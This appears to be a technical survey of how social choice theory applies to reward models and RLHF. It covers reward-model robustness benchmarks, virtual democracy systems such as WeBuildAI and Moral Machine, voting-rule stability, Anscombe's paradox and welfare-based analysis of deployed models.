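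A linear reward automatically satisfies part of the axiom, because two responses with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same reward as long as the parameter vector is not too long. The other part can still fail, because near-duplicates add comparisons in some directions, which changes the parameters. In the earlier two-prompt example, extra copies of one comparison changed the ranking on a prompt.

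The guarantee also depends on choices that no voter made, which Halpern and colleagues list as the embedding, the distance and the space of possible responses. They conclude that users of the method don't have to find duplicates, but must instead specify when responses count as close. In the square example, multiplying the first number in every embedding by ten leaves the available linear rewards unchanged, but changes the weights of the three original responses from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

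Annotators can also value two close responses very differently. Every programmer, for example, would prefer the correct program in the earlier RewardBench pair to its nearly identical faulty copy. The assumption about annotators' rewards then holds only with a very large constant, and the guarantee may apply only at tiny distances.

Procaccia and colleagues connect their method to unseen text by showing that the weighted loss equals the loss over the entire space of responses if each unlabelled response has the same comparisons and reward as its nearest labelled neighbour. This assumption is a reasonable approximation where labelled responses are dense and the distance between responses reflects what people care about.

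### How much detail the embedding should keep

A richer embedding distinguishes more responses, which might seem to be an unqualified improvement. Dong and colleagues argue that it also exposes more disagreement that no single score can represent. They compare a reward model's average Bradley-Terry loss, $\mathcal{L}(r)$, with the loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ of an ideal predictor that knows the share of people who prefer each response in every pair. The difference has two parts:

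$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $p$ is the true share who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\tilde p$ is the average of $p$ over all pairs that the embedding does not distinguish from this one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another and is zero when they are equal. The embedding loss comes from merging pairs that people judge differently. The agreement cost comes from fitting the averaged shares $\tilde p$ with a single score per response.

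Their example with three responses and two binary features shows how a richer embedding can shift the loss from one part to the other. The responses form a Condorcet cycle with two-thirds majorities. With the best possible rewards, the average losses over pairs of different responses are:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
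| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With both features, the reward model could give each response a different reward, but equal rewards fit best because of the cycle, so the extra feature does not improve the fit.

Dong and colleagues prove a general lower bound for each part. As the embedding gets richer, the bound on the embedding loss falls, while the bound on the agreement cost, which is based on how common Condorcet cycles are, rises. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They conclude that the best number of dimensions depends on the dataset.

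The measurements do not show that a richer embedding is inherently worse. Dong and colleagues assume that each richer embedding preserves every distinction the poorer ones make. Any reward function possible with the poorer embedding is then also possible with the richer one, with the same loss, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. If the measured total rises, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting, noisy estimates or limits on the rewards like those in their theorem. For new text, extra dimensions carry a different risk, because the same number of comparisons must determine more parameters.

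Dong and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each round refits the embedding and the reward and then multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(\beta r)$. This process can stop changing only when all the responses the language model still writes have the same reward. They call this endpoint degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything. But their process has no penalty for moving away from the original language model, so equal rewards could also mean that only the highest-scoring responses are left.

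### Measurements on reworded and unfamiliar prompts

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether leading reward models keep their rankings when the text changes in ways that should not matter. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench and applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. All ten reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that output a score, the one that was originally most accurate no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

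A reward model can learn the wrong pattern from its data. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If $s$ is the annotators' score for response $y$, and $\tilde y$ is an automatic paraphrase of $y$, training minimises the average of

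$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$. This resembles the requirement that near-duplicates get nearly equal rewards, except that a language model's paraphrases define what counts as close. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which omits the second term:

| Category | Ordinary: original text | Ordinary: changed text | With paraphrases: original text | With paraphrases: changed text |
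|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also made the reward model more robust to very different changes to the text. On chat, changes other than paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 8.3 points, down from 15.9. However, the new model was somewhat less accurate on the original text, and on safety it was less accurate on both the original and the changed text. In up to 59% of comparisons, an AI judge preferred the responses of language models that used the new reward model.

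Rewording the prompt can also change a ranking. Zhou and Li tested this in RMGAP, their benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses, each suited to a different prompt. For example, a lawyer drafting documents needs a short, formal definition of armed robbery, while a workshop for teenagers needs a long, casual explanation. Each prompt has three wordings with the same meaning, and a reward model is consistent if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three.

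| Model and method | Correct order within a pair | Correct first choice of four | Same ranking under all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one score per response | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four responses at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but the much larger language model's rankings depend far more on wording. The benchmark also supports the finding about explicit and implicit reward models. Of two models built from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, the explicit one ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4%. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so these rates may differ for text that people write.

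These studies measure accuracy and stability. They can't test Pareto optimality or pairwise majority consistency, because that would require several people's judgements of each new pair, and both benchmarks give only one correct answer. But anyone who can check a maths solution would presumably prefer the correct one, so most of the 27% of errors after the format swap probably contradict a preference that informed people share.

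Rankings that change with a prompt's wording are harder to interpret. If people's preferences do not depend on the wording, a model that orders two responses differently under two wordings must contradict those preferences at least once. But people may disagree about the two responses or have no strong preference between them, for example when both suit the prompt badly.

Apparently no one has published a count of how often trained reward models violate unanimous or majority preferences on held-out prompts. The reversal rates from the deliberation-data experiment in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* are for statements used in training. The closest measurement comes from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains several reward models together so that the share of them preferring a response matches the share of annotators who do. On held-out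 prompts, groups of two to four models often came noticeably closer to the annotators' split than an ideal single model that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at around six models. However, this measure averages over all pairs rather than counting violations.

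## Voting afresh on each new prompt, and matching its effect with one model

A reward model's scoring function is fixed before a new prompt arrives, so an axiom that holds on the training data may fail on responses to that prompt. A developer can avoid this problem by holding a vote on each new prompt. Polling a thousand people before every answer is impractical, but a computer can predict how each of them would vote. Researchers call this approach virtual democracy.

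### Predicted voters

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance from the donor and local poverty. The researchers fitted a model, defined by a parameter vector, to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and each then chose the model that represented them better. When a donation arrives, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers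 had, and no less efficiently.

Each parameter vector describes one person, so fitting it involves no compromise between people. The compromise happens later, in a vote on a specific list of options, and voting theorists proved their results for this setting. The Borda count is Pareto optimal on any such list, including the possible recipients of a new donation. However, this guarantee applies to the preferences the models predict, which may differ from those the people would have stated.

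*Generative Social Choice* (2023) points out that systems like this one predict preferences over a fixed set of alternatives and do not generate new ones. In a chatbot, a language model would first have to write the candidate responses, and the vote could only choose among those. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects more broadly that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for people to govern an algorithm democratically.

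### Averaging the voters, and stability across lists

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had earlier applied the idea to self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. They used 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom such a car should spare. They fitted a parameter vector $\beta_i$ to each person's choices, using a normal curve instead of the logistic one. A car in an emergency cannot run 1.3 million models, so they averaged all the vectors into one in advance. This summary model predicts a distribution of rankings for any list of options, and the car applies a voting rule to that distribution.

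The choice of voting rule does not matter, provided the rule treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in a ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest score under the average vector is a winner under every such rule. In the summary model, if $a$ scores higher than $b$, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped, so $b$ wins only if $a$ also wins.

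The system is in effect a linear reward model whose parameter vector is the average of the voters' vectors, and it no longer holds a vote. Because this average is a nonnegative sum of the voters' vectors, the model satisfies Pareto optimality over all comparison directions for the predicted voters, but it can overrule a majority of them. In the earlier example with margins of 1, 1 and −5 for $a$ over $b$, the voters' own models choose $a$ 56% of the time on average, but the summary model chooses $b$ because the average margin is negative. Such cases were rare on the Moral Machine data, where the summary model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten.

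Averaging also gives the system a property that concerns new cases directly. Let $f(A)$ be the set of winners from a list $A$. A system is *stable* if, for every shorter list $B$ taken from $A$,

$$f(A)\cap B = f(B) \quad\text{whenever } f(A)\cap B \text{ is not empty.}$$

Stability means that when a list is shortened and some of its winners remain, those winners and no others should win on the shorter list. Without stability, a system that faces many overlapping lists can make inconsistent choices.

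A Borda count over separate voters is not stable. In an example from the paper, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter in each half, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. If u and v are removed, y gets 3 points and x gets 2, so y wins, although the voters' rankings haven't changed. The summary model is stable under the Borda count and the Copeland rule, since both choose the option with the model's highest score, and removing other options doesn't change that score.

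Stability conflicts with majority rule. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and a system follows the majority whenever only two options remain. Whichever option wins among all three, another option beats it when the third is removed. A three-way tie is also unstable, because removing any option leaves two that are no longer tied. A single score avoids the inconsistency by sometimes going against a majority.

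### When the predictions are wrong

The accuracy of the predicted votes depends on the accuracy of the individual models. In simulations with 20 voters, 10 features and 5 options, Noothigattu and colleagues found that the predicted vote had the same winner as the true one 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine data have 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per person. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel when the models are combined.

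Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how well linear models of individuals predict choices that weren't used to fit the models. Average accuracy was 87.8% for decisions about who should receive a kidney, 79.5% for food donations, 74.5% for chatbot responses and 60.1% for Moral Machine dilemmas, where guessing would score 50%. Part of the error comes from people's inconsistency. When participants in the kidney study were asked the same question again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time.

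Errors of this size matter for Pareto optimality because the axiom applies only when the voters are unanimous. Suppose 19 people all prefer $a$ to $b$, and each person's model independently gets this pair right with probability 90%. All 19 predictions are right only 13.5% of the time. Otherwise, the axiom no longer guarantees that $a$ ranks above $b$, even though everyone prefers it. A majority vote between the two would still almost certainly choose $a$, since the probability that at least ten models are wrong is about 4 in a million.

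Errors that the models share are more dangerous. If everyone prefers $a$ for a reason the features don't capture, all 19 models may predict $b$. Pareto optimality, applied to these predictions, then requires the system to choose $b$ even though everyone prefers $a$.

The choice of voting rule affects how much prediction errors change the outcome. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) assume that a predicted ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair on which it contradicts the voter's true ranking. The predictions therefore often swap options that the voter ranks next to each other, but rarely swap options far apart. The Borda count is robust to such errors. If two options' average Borda scores differ by enough, the chance that the predicted vote reverses them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Kahng and colleagues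 also prove that no rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency is robust in this sense.

Prediction errors can flip a majority. Suppose 60% of voters rank $a$ immediately above $b$, and 40% rank $b$ ten places above $a$. If the models order neighbouring options correctly 75% of the time and distant ones almost always, only 45% of the predicted rankings put $a$ above $b$. A rule that follows the majority then chooses $b$, although most voters prefer $a$, and adding voters makes this more certain. The Borda count gives $b$ the higher score on both the true and the predicted rankings. Bradley-Terry training with free scores violates majority consistency because it follows the Borda count. It has been criticised for this, but following the Borda count is an advantage when the votes are predictions.

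Similar problems arise on platforms that use predicted votes to fill gaps in public consultations. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* that these predictions can amplify, suppress or reorder the patterns of support among participants.

### Majorities that lose most of the votes

Even with perfect predictions, an axiom that holds on every prompt may not give people a good deal overall. Suppose five voters choose between responses A and B on each of three prompts:

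| Voter | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | A | B | 1 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | A | 3 |
| 5 | A | A | A | 3 |
| Majority | A | A | A | |

Response A wins every prompt by three votes to two, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three prompts. Most voters therefore lose on most prompts, even though the majority decides every one. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

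Differences in how much people care can make the result worse. Suppose three voters have these margins for A over B:

| Voter | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total if A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A again wins every prompt, this time by two to one. But all three voters would be better off if B won every prompt. No prompt has a unanimous preference, so majority voting satisfies Pareto optimality on each prompt, but it violates Pareto optimality for the three prompts together.

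One approach is to choose voting rules for the whole series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that averaging the voters' models can underweight minorities. It tests proportional rules on the Moral Machine data, where each voter is a model of one country. Another approach is to measure directly what a deployed model does for each person across all prompts.

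### Adding up a model's effect on each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues take the second approach. They treat deployment as a long series of choices between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the comparison direction of choice $z$, and $\theta_n$ the parameter vector of person $n$, so that the person's margin for the first response is $\langle\theta_n,\alpha_z\rangle$. A model with parameter vector $\theta$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)$. The person's welfare is their average gain compared with a model that picks at random:

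$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\langle\theta_n,\alpha_z\rangle\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The average runs over the choices that come up in deployment. Since $\theta_n$ is the same for all of them, it can move outside the average:

$$U_n(\theta) = \langle\theta_n,\psi(\theta)\rangle, \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

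The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the model's *impact*. It measures how much of each feature the model delivers, while $\theta_n$ measures how much person $n$ values each feature. Doubling the impact doubles everyone's gain or loss, but doubling the parameter vector does not, because no response can have a probability above 1.

Any way of making the choices, including a vote, gives the first response some probability $p_z$ on each choice $z$, so its impact is $\mathbb{E}_z[(p_z-\tfrac12)\alpha_z]$. For finitely many choices, the possible impacts form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents. By the main theorem, each impact in the interior comes from exactly one parameter vector, ignoring any part of the vector that affects none of the choices. A model can only approach impacts on the boundary, as its parameter vector gets longer.

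The proof uses a convex function that is closely related to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose every $p_z$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and use these probabilities as training labels. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle}\big) - p_z\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle\Big].$$

It has a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\langle\theta,\alpha_z\rangle)\,\alpha_z\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z\,\alpha_z\big].$$

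Subtracting $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_z[\alpha_z]$ from both sides shows that the fitted model and the vote have the same impact. With free scores, Bradley-Terry training gets each response's average win rate right but can get individual match-ups wrong. Similarly, here it gets the average effect along each embedding entry right but can be wrong on individual prompts.

### The same total from different decisions

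Because welfare depends only on the impact, one parameter vector can stand in for a vote on every prompt. An example shows how little the two may have in common. Three voters have the parameter vectors $(1,-3)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and three choices are equally common:

| Comparison direction | Voter 1's margin | Voter 2's margin | Voter 3's margin | Majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −3 | 1 | First response |
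| (0, 1) | −3 | 1 | 1 | First response |
| (1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 2 | Second response |

No linear reward can follow the majority on all three choices, because a vector with positive margins on the first two directions also has a positive margin on their sum, and the majority's third choice goes against that sum. The third choice therefore cancels the first two, and the majority's total impact is zero. The parameter vector $(0,0)$ also has zero impact, and it gives a model that tosses a coin on every prompt. All three voters do as well on average under the coin tosses as under majority rule. For example, under majority rule voter 1 wins the first and third choices, worth 1 and 2, and loses the second, worth 3, for a net of zero.

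Wojtowicz and colleagues are most interested in random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn voter decides. Drawing a new voter for each prompt has the same average impact as drawing one voter for all of them. They show that a single parameter vector matches this impact exactly if the impact lies inside the polytope, and in the limit if it lies on the boundary.

Ordinary RLHF already does something similar. If the training comparisons match those in deployment, including how often each occurs, and training minimizes the loss, the reward model has the same effect as drawing a random annotator to answer each prompt. This is a random dictatorship if annotators always choose the response they prefer and each labels the same share of every comparison.

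The result is compatible with Ge and colleagues' counterexamples to RLHF. In the six-candidate example adapted from their proof, all three voters prefer $c'$ to $c$, and Bradley-Terry training returns the vector $(0.42, 0.09)$. If the fifteen possible comparisons are equally common in deployment, this vector matches the impact of a random dictatorship. A randomly drawn voter always chooses $c'$ over $c$, while the matching model does so only 49% of the time. Each voter exactly makes up the loss on this pair across the other fourteen, so each has the same welfare under both systems. The model still overrides a unanimous preference when judged by its answer to that one prompt.

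### Unanimity and strategyproofness for the deployed model

Wojtowicz and colleagues state two axioms for the deployed model as a whole:

- *Unanimity*: if all voters have exactly the same parameter vector, the outcome is the impact that is best for that vector.
- *Strategyproofness*: no voter can increase their own expected welfare by reporting a false parameter vector.

Both hold for any method that settles each prompt by a vote in which extra support for a response never hurts it and unanimous support guarantees that it wins. Random dictatorship and majority voting with an odd number of voters qualify. Such methods are strategyproof because a voter's welfare is a sum over prompts, and the voter's report affects each prompt only through the response it supports there. Supporting the preferred response is best on every prompt, and a truthful report always does this.

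This version of unanimity is much weaker than Pareto optimality, because voters who agree on many prompts but differ on one don't meet its condition. The three voters with margins of 1, 1 and −3 show what it permits. If the three prompts are equally common, each voter's welfare is:

| Method | How often A wins | Welfare of each voter |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each prompt | 100% | −0.17 |
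| Random dictatorship | 67% | −0.06 |
| Coin toss on each prompt | 50% | 0 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | +0.17 |

Majority vote and random dictatorship satisfy both axioms, yet every voter would prefer to toss coins. In a related result, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed chances of drawing each voter, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible average welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care strongly about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite.

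The method in the last row scales up the average of the voters' vectors until the model's choices are nearly certain. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, it respects every unanimous preference, even on prompts outside the deployment distribution. But voters can manipulate it by exaggerating. If two voters have margins of 1 and −2 on a prompt, the second voter's preferred response wins. The first can reverse the result by claiming a margin of 3.

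RLHF is open to the same tactic when annotators' choices are partly random and depend on how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an annotator can then always gain by reporting a longer version of their true vector, so no report is best. The incentive disappears only in the limit where annotators always choose the response they prefer. A developer must therefore choose between a method that guarantees Pareto optimality on every prompt but rewards exaggeration, and one that removes the incentive to exaggerate but can override unanimous preferences once a single model replaces the vote.

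A developer can also limit how much anyone loses by setting a minimum welfare for each person. Each person's welfare is linear in the impact, so these minimums are linear constraints, and a linear program can find the impact with the highest average welfare that meets them. This impact also maximises a weighted sum of welfare in which people at their minimum may get extra weight. However, the minimums can eliminate other people's gains. In the five-voter example of Anscombe's paradox, suppose every margin is 1 or −1 and nobody may do worse than under random choice. Only an impact of zero meets this condition, so voters 4 and 5 lose their entire gain.

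### Results on four kinds of decision

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these impacts from people's recorded choices about kidney patients, food donations, chatbot responses and Moral Machine dilemmas. The food data come from the 412 Food Rescue project, with 19 participants. The chatbot data cover 2,387 annotators and describe each response by 15 features. The table shows how much of the highest possible average welfare a random dictatorship gives up, next to the average gap between the majority's and the minority's share of the vote:

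| Decision | Average gap between the two sides | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss from drawing a random voter is smaller when people agree more. The losses are well short of the worst case, but a loss of a quarter on chatbot responses is a lot to give up to remove the incentive to lie.

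On the chatbot data, RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising average welfare each left some annotators worse off than random choice did. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it further. Most of this drop came from a few people whose minimum was hard to meet.

The paper also estimates how each person's participation affects everyone else, but some of these estimates are very noisy. Splitting each person's choices in half and repeating the calculation gave two sets of results, with a correlation of 0.90 for kidney allocation, 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for Moral Machine.

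The researchers calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not train a language model. They also used the recorded comparisons as the deployment distribution, so the results do not show how the methods perform on new prompts.

### What the match depends on

The framework assumes that people's preferences are linear in the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding a squared term for each feature, which raised accuracy in predicting kidney decisions from 87.8% to 89.1%. If the models with squared terms are correct, deploying as though preferences were linear reduces welfare by 1.1% for kidney decisions and by at most 4.0% on the other datasets. These small losses are reassuring for those features, but they do not show whether the features leave out something people care about. The guarantees also require the embedding to stay fixed during training.

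A second assumption is that the developer knows each person's parameter vector. If the annotators are a random sample of the population, the expected welfare lost by using their average vector instead of the population's shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of annotators. This bound accounts for error from sampling people but not for error in fitting their vectors. For Moral Machine, the fitting errors were large enough that predictions were right only 60% of the time.

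The developer must also know how often each kind of prompt will come up. In the example, coin tosses match majority rule only when the three choices are equally common. If the third choice falls to 20% and the other two rise to 40% each, voter 3 gains 0.2 under majority rule and each of the other voters loses 0.2, while the coin tosses still give everyone zero. Voting separately on each prompt would require no such forecast, but the voters' models would have to run every time.
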